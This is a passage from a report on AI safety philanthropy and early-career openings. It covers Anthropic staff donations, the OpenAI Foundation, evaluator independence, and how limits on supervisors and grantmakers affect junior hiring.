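Donors can avoid most funding pitches by using an adviser or a pooled fund. Coefficient Giving seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy offers a similar service. Using an adviser or fund adds another decision before the money reaches applicants, but it may also help newcomers, since few of them know anyone at Anthropic. An unknown applicant has a better chance with a small-grant fund that takes open applications than with a private donor.

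### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and can appoint its board, owns 26% of the company, so it does not have to wait for staff to donate. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation has three initial programmes, including life sciences and AI Resilience. It describes AI Resilience as support for practical technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. That could include grants for research on controlling advanced models, but also for work that few people would call AI safety.

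The OpenAI Foundation's largest announced sums in autumn 2026 were for purposes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. Two weeks later, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) listed 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, for community services, the arts and local journalism. A similar fund launched in 2025 was also worth $50 million.

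These three sums add up to $225 million, less than 0.2% of the value of the foundation's stake. They don't show how much AI Resilience spends, so nobody can use them to estimate openings in AI safety. AI Resilience could still become important to the field. If it gave out $125 million, as much as the health data programme, that would equal more than a third of Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding for technical safety, security and field-building.

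The OpenAI Safety Fellowship and the 2023 Superalignment grants are separate from donations of AI company shares, because OpenAI itself announced them. A newcomer could benefit from both sources, though a fall in OpenAI's value might affect both at once.

### What $100 million a year would pay for

The number of early-career posts that donors could support depends on four things:

posts = annual donations × share going to AI safety × share of that spent on early-career posts ÷ yearly cost per post

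If AI company staff gave $100 million a year, 30% of it went to AI safety, and the organisations that received it spent 20% of that on early-career posts, those posts would get $6 million a year. McAleese estimates that a nonprofit employee on a salary of $100,000 costs about $200,000 a year, so the $6 million would support about 30 people at that salary.

The 30% and 20% are assumptions. Anthropic staff may also give to global health, animal welfare or political campaigns, and no survey shows how they will divide their money. The 20% is below the 30% early-career share of openings assumed for the whole field, because senior people cost more and organisations also pay for computing and offices.

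The next table keeps the 20% fixed and varies the other two assumptions. The lowest cost, $100,000, is Eth's figure for an independent researcher who is only just worth funding. The highest, $350,000, is about twice the lowest salary that Google advertised for a safety research engineer at DeepMind in 2026.

| Share of donations going to AI safety | $100,000 per post | $200,000 per post | $350,000 per post |
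|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 30% | 60 | 30 | 17 |
| 60% | 120 | 60 | 34 |

If organisations spent only 10% of the money on early-career posts, every figure would halve.

Donors can sustain these posts from year to year, but only new or vacated posts count as openings. In the first year, all 30 posts in the central example would be open. If people then stayed for two years on average before being promoted or leaving, about 15 posts would open each year, adding 16% to the estimated 93 early-career openings a year in the field.

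The same $6 million would pay for more fellowship places than jobs. A MATS place in summer 2026 cost $27,000 in stipend and computing, before housing, meals and staff, so the money would cover about 220 places. Each lasts only 12 weeks, so together they provide about 51 years of work. The same donation could be reported as "220 new openings" or "30 new jobs", depending on how it was spent.

The sum in the example is small compared with the pledges. Staff pledges and the company match were worth $76 billion at $95 a share. Giving that evenly over 20 years would provide $3.8 billion a year, enough to fund about 1,140 early-career posts under the central assumptions. That is slightly more than the whole field's estimated staff in 2025, and employers could not hire and supervise so many beginners at once.

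### How the risk differs from FTX

Unlike the money that FTX's estate clawed back, these donations would come from staff who had lawfully earned their shares. Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio Detection, argues that charities would keep such donations even if the AI industry collapsed. His view is not a legal opinion, but he knows the problem well because the FTX estate sued SecureBio.

Kaufman's argument is convincing for an employee's own shares, because a later failure of the company would not make the employee's gift improper. It is less complete for the company's own cash gifts, because the two-year rule used against FTX's grantees could in principle apply to gifts from any firm that turned out to have been insolvent. This looks unlikely for Anthropic, given its large cash reserves.

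The larger risk is that the money never arrives, or that much less of it does. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. TechCrunch's total for the fund, staff pledges and match fell from $156 billion to $144 billion between Thursday and Monday. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That put them at about $120, which would make the same promises worth nearly $200 billion.

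Price changes matter even for a single gift. Suppose an early employee gives 10,000 shares and the 3-for-1 match brings the total to 40,000. Those shares are worth $3.3 million at $83 and $4.8 million at $120. The extra $1.5 million would pay for seven nonprofit jobs for a year at $200,000 each. Selling the shares soon after the lock-up would fix the amount, but a donor-advised fund that keeps them remains exposed to price changes.

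A fall in AI share prices could also reduce several sources of money at once. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and the labs that hire safety researchers depend on investors. An AI crash could therefore reduce grantees' funding, as happened in 2022, but this time it could also affect lab fellowships and safety jobs.

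Organisations can limit the damage by counting pledged money as income only when it arrives. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But a group of donors who all work at Anthropic is less diversified than it looks, because the value of all their gifts depends on one company. For a junior person, the safest job is one that the employer already has enough cash to fund for its full term.

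### Who should take the money

Some of the nonprofits that could receive these donations test Anthropic's models, check its safety claims or campaign for laws that would restrict it. Critics worry that these organisations will become less willing to criticise the company if its staff fund their work. A damaging report could lower the share price and so reduce the next year's donations, and the nonprofits' directors would know this without anyone threatening them. Donors could also influence the field by funding the groups they agree with, which would then grow faster than the others.

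Transformer expects campaign groups such as PauseAI to get little of the money, and organisations that do evaluations, alignment research or moderate policy work to get more. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". This is weak evidence, since a grantmaker can reject a campaign group for many reasons and her group would have gained from a grant. Still, if Transformer is right, newcomers who want to campaign for a halt to AI development will see fewer new openings than those who want to test models.

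In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. The new version recommends outside reviews of companies' safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, pointed out that the company's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. Such a nonprofit may have to choose between the donations and the review work.

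METR has chosen to refuse the donations. It states on its website that it cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which should also cover gifts that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. The policy METR described to Transformer was narrower, covering AI companies, their executives and people METR works with directly on major risk decisions, but METR said it was generally stricter in practice.

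METR has taken no funding from AI companies, but it still depends on them for a significant amount of free access to their models, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. Losing that access could disrupt its work, though it would not stop METR from paying its staff.

Refusing donations from lab staff makes hiring harder. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, explains that it has to compete with frontier labs for the people it needs. When lab shares rise in value, those people become more expensive to attract, and METR cannot use donations from lab staff to keep up. If Anthropic staff pay for more of the field's fellowships and research, donors without ties to the labs could make up for this by moving their own money to METR.

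Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from large AI labs. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a long-established AI safety nonprofit) had no published conflict-of-interest policies on donations from lab staff.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, supports Anthropic staff using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than any other subject. But he also thinks that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that the whole industry needs some form of accountability. A donor's expertise helps them choose good research without making reviewers any more independent of them.

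Donors who give through a grantmaker need not know which organisations receive the money, and the recipients need not know who gave it. This separation is less effective if the grantmaker has its own interest in the company. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson. That removes their private gain, but a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the price rises. Coefficient Giving has called for more funders of AI safety, who might support work that it overlooks.

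The objection to taking money from lab staff is strongest for organisations that publish judgements on particular companies. It is much weaker for courses, fellowships and basic research on how models work. Fellows who hope for a job at Anthropic may avoid criticising it whoever pays their stipend. If evaluators and auditors refused money from lab staff and training programmes accepted it, the field could keep its reviewers more independent and probably lose few early-career openings.

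## What limits the number of juniors that new money can employ

Donations from AI company shares could in theory pay for more early-career posts than there are people working in the field, but employers would not create that many. Each junior needs a supervisor, a grantmaker has to approve the money, and the employer has to prefer hiring a beginner to hiring an experienced researcher or running a few more AI agents.

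### Too few supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They worked at labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funding organisations and government bodies. They said technical work was mainly short of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so an organisation with money to spare may still hold back from hiring them.

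Teichman wrote up his impressions and did not count answers, so his study doesn't show how many of the 23 put supervision first. MATS raises donations to train junior researchers, so it has an interest in the subject. But it gains little by reporting that employers cannot absorb the people it trains, which makes this finding more believable.

The study is much weaker on governance, where Teichman did fewer interviews. Those interviewees said that many technically strong candidates do not know how agencies, legislatures and regulators work, and that people learn this mainly by working in or near government. If that is right, a newcomer to policy may need a government placement more than a research mentor. There is little other evidence to test this, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no recent public information about hiring at governance organisations.

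Some larger organisations had senior people with time to supervise more juniors but could not get approval to add staff.

MATS's own records also seem inconsistent with a mentor shortage. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS planned to take 80. Another 115 applied to mentor the following summer. The number of fellows per mentor has also fallen. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. By 2026, it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

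Mentoring a fellow for 12 weeks, however, is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. MATS turned down more than half of the 87 prospective mentors, mostly because of outside advisers' ratings. Some of the 38 it accepted then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and the program filled only 77 of its 80 places even after using its waiting list. The field probably has spare capacity for short-term mentoring but much less for managing junior staff.

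### When extra money stops adding posts

Suppose a group of employers has 20 senior researchers, whose salaries are already paid for, and each junior costs $200,000 a year, as in the earlier estimates for nonprofits. The number of junior posts is then the smaller of two amounts:

- junior budget ÷ cost per junior
- senior researchers × juniors each can supervise

| Junior budget per year | 1 junior each | 2 juniors each | 3 juniors each |
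|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $4 million | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $8 million | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| $12 million | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| $16 million | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If each senior researcher can supervise two juniors, extra money adds posts until the junior budget reaches $8 million. Doubling that budget to $16 million adds no more posts, and the employers will put the extra $8 million into computing, higher pay or reserves.

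Openings would then fall, as they do whenever growth stops. If juniors stay two years and employers expand from 20 junior posts to 40 in one year, there are 30 openings that year and 20 each year after.

No one has published how many junior employees each supervisor supports. Mentors who applied to MATS asked for an average of 2.6 fellows each, and the mentors who were accepted had about two. About ten members of DeepMind's safety team advised some 50 people who were not on staff in a year.

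### Grantmakers and founders

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and believes that good grants go unmade because there are so few of them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote that he expected a new grantmaker there to move at least $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away another $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 more grantmakers.

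80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also puts the need in the dozens and warns that much of the new money could take years to spend. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the writer's former employer, so this view is not fully independent.

The clearest evidence that grantmakers' time can limit openings comes from the LTFF. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database shows only 20 for 2025 and an incomplete count of 13 for 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety rose steeply in those two years, and when the LTFF closed, it had enough money but too few managers.

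A shortage of grantmakers also pushes money towards large grants, which take less work per dollar. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Organisations that receive such sums then have to find supervisors. Irving's move to Resolution did not increase the number of senior researchers in the field.

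Several people replied to Muehlhauser, disputing the shortage. One estimated that the field had about 1,400 staff and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that much of the job is finding people who don't yet work in the field. A part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations with funding gaps wanted money from other donors, while others were waiting for his staff to have time to look at them.

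In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an LTFF manager doubts that more hours of evaluation are the field's greatest need. The manager puts more weight on noticing good ideas that others have overlooked, which full-time grantmakers may be badly placed to do.

Grantmaking capacity has grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Lightcone Commons, which relies on part-time evaluators, now expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, roughly twice what it originally planned. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving still said staff time was its main constraint, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have filled its vacancies or been between hiring rounds.

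BlueDot Impact makes many small grants quickly. It made about 1,250 in the first ten months of 2026, more than the LTFF made in nine years. On average, it decides on its smaller grants in five days and its career-transition grants in 12 days. In September it also took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers. But the average BlueDot grant was only about $7,300, and many paid for a project, an event or travel, so most did not fund a paid position.

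Money still limits some small projects. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai, a new initiative with $1 million to give away, endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and the money covered 33. At the same average grant size, funding all 91 would have cost about $2.8 million.

The evidence on founders is mostly anecdotal. Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field drives potential founders away by giving researchers more status and pay than people who start organisations. He reports that applications to MATS grow 2.2-fold a year from mentors and 1.8-fold from fellows, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. These figures suggest that something after the application stage limits growth, but they don't show that it is a shortage of founders, because MATS's own size also limits how many researchers it can train.

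Habryka replied that existing organisations such as Anthropic, DeepMind and FAR AI could take in plenty of people, though he thought this would often do harm. A founder of Apollo Research had argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing organisations were growing too slowly to use the available talent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and no incubator that had reported one.

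Sources agree more about the shortage of people who run organisations day to day. Kairos and Constellation, which both train people for the field, describe a large gap in programme managers, operators and chiefs of staff. Junior people could learn these jobs, but most training programmes prepare them for research. An organisation that finds a good head of operations may then be able to hire several researchers.

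### Why employers prefer experience

Employers prefer experienced people largely because supervisors are scarce. Teichman's interviewees said they could not risk hiring mistakes, so they looked for people who could work independently from the start. They trusted having worked with a candidate themselves, or a recommendation from a researcher they knew, far more than credentials or interviews. One dismissed academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

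Their caution is understandable, because MATS applications poorly predicted mentors' later ratings. Some employers said that even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. AI start-ups in general also seem to favour trial periods. Of the 325 entry-level roles that Fast AI Jobs found in August 2026, 255 were internships.

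Some selectors would rather leave a place empty than lower their standard. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite having far more applicants than places. A lack of money or mentors would not explain the empty places. The claim comes partly from the author's unpublished research, so its scale is unknown.

Coefficient Giving offers a counterexample. Muehlhauser says that its generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and that four early-career hires on his team all moved large sums within 18 months. But he adds that the team can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. If supervisors were easier to find, employers would probably be more willing to hire beginners for other jobs too.

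Fear of another funding shock could also lead organisations to favour experienced candidates. If an organisation has a two-year grant and a junior needs a year to become productive, the junior will do one year of useful work before the grant ends, while an experienced researcher may do nearly two. Directors have good reason to think this way after FTX's collapse, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Neither Teichman's study nor *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions this concern. Longer grants should reduce any such fear, and several large grants now last three years, including BlueDot Impact's $25.6 million grant.

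### AI agents and junior work

The most direct statements about AI replacing junior work at a safety employer come from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a June 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, he described a "barbell" hiring pattern. He said Anthropic was hiring more senior people than before, because AI multiplies the value of their ideas. It was also hiring people very early in their careers who had grown up with AI tools, but some teams were taking slightly fewer young people than they used to.

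The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports a similar interview with Clark, but its headline is much stronger than "slightly fewer".

As an example from safety research, Clark described a researcher who gives nine Claude agents different areas to investigate. He said the agents produce formulaic work without that direction. This arrangement makes the senior researcher's judgement more valuable and leaves fewer routine experiments for a junior to learn on.

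Teichman heard much the same about engineering. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, but junior ones often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations he spoke to expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. When interviewed, though, they still strongly preferred "iterators", people who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, work that many juniors do. A reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up and was told that nobody had formally checked. Employers' statements about their current needs are therefore better evidence than their forecast.

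Directing agents may also take up time that senior researchers would otherwise spend supervising juniors. If it took two-thirds of that time, the limit in the example above would fall from three juniors per senior researcher to one, and the 20 senior researchers could supervise 20 juniors instead of 60. Extra money could make this worse, because an employer can buy more computing for agents faster than it can hire supervisors. But a junior who uses agents well gets more done per hour of supervision, and so is a better hire than before.

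No published data show how many juniors safety teams hired before and after agents became common. Clark was speaking about Anthropic as a whole. The company's fellowship for safety research grew to about 150 places in 2026, so its early-career places may have increased even if some teams hired fewer young employees.

Evidence from the wider job market is also inconclusive. Fast AI Jobs cites research that found a 13% to 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, but notes that other analysts blame a general slowdown in hiring. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found somewhat weaker job-finding rates among young workers in highly exposed roles. He accepts that the 2021 hiring boom, concentrated in the same roles, could have distorted the comparison, and mentions a paper that attributes the pattern to remote work. AI safety differs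 from most of this market because its funding is growing fast.

### What money can change, and how soon

Donors can pay for mentors, managers and new organisations as well as for junior salaries. The times in this table are rough estimates of how long each would take to produce new junior places. The first two estimates have the most evidence.

| Use of the money | Evidence | Time to new junior places |
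|---|---|---|
| More fellowship places with willing mentors | Mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows and got 77 | 3–6 months |
| Expanding training organisations | BlueDot and Kairos at least doubled their staff in six months | 6–12 months |
| More grantmakers | Two teams grew 2.5-fold to threefold in a year | 1–2 years |
| New research organisations | Few published timings | 1–2 years |
| Training today's juniors to supervise | A fellowship and extension take 9–15 months, then several years of work follow | 3–5 years |

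Fellowships respond fastest to new money. In winter 2024–25, mentors wanted 146 more fellows than they got. Taking them all would have cost MATS about $3.9 million in stipends and computing at 2026 rates, excluding housing, meals and staff. A realistic expansion would have been smaller, because taking all 146 would have meant accepting mentors whom MATS's advisers had rated poorly.

Training organisations can also grow quickly. BlueDot went from six staff to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Kairos, which has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. Some of these new jobs may suit juniors. But both organisations exist to bring more people into the field, so their growth will also add applicants for junior research posts.

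*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so research managers could ease the shortage of supervisors without years of training. In the earlier example, 20 senior researchers each supervise two juniors. If four research managers, at $250,000 each, took over enough of the routine supervision for every senior researcher to handle a third junior, employers could add 20 juniors for $5 million, with $4 million going to the juniors and $1 million to the managers. Each new place would cost $250,000 instead of $200,000.

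New organisations take longer to employ many juniors because their founders must first recruit senior researchers. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million and is aimed partly at staff of frontier labs. Higher pay helps an organisation recruit senior researchers, but the field gains supervisors only if they come from universities or from technology jobs outside safety, rather than from another safety employer. These newcomers may need months to learn the subject.

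The slowest remedy is to wait for juniors to become supervisors. People hired with donations that arrive in mid-2027 would reach that stage between about 2030 and 2032. Coefficient Giving cites a similar delay as one reason for spending so much in 2026. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it considers money more valuable to them now than in two years.
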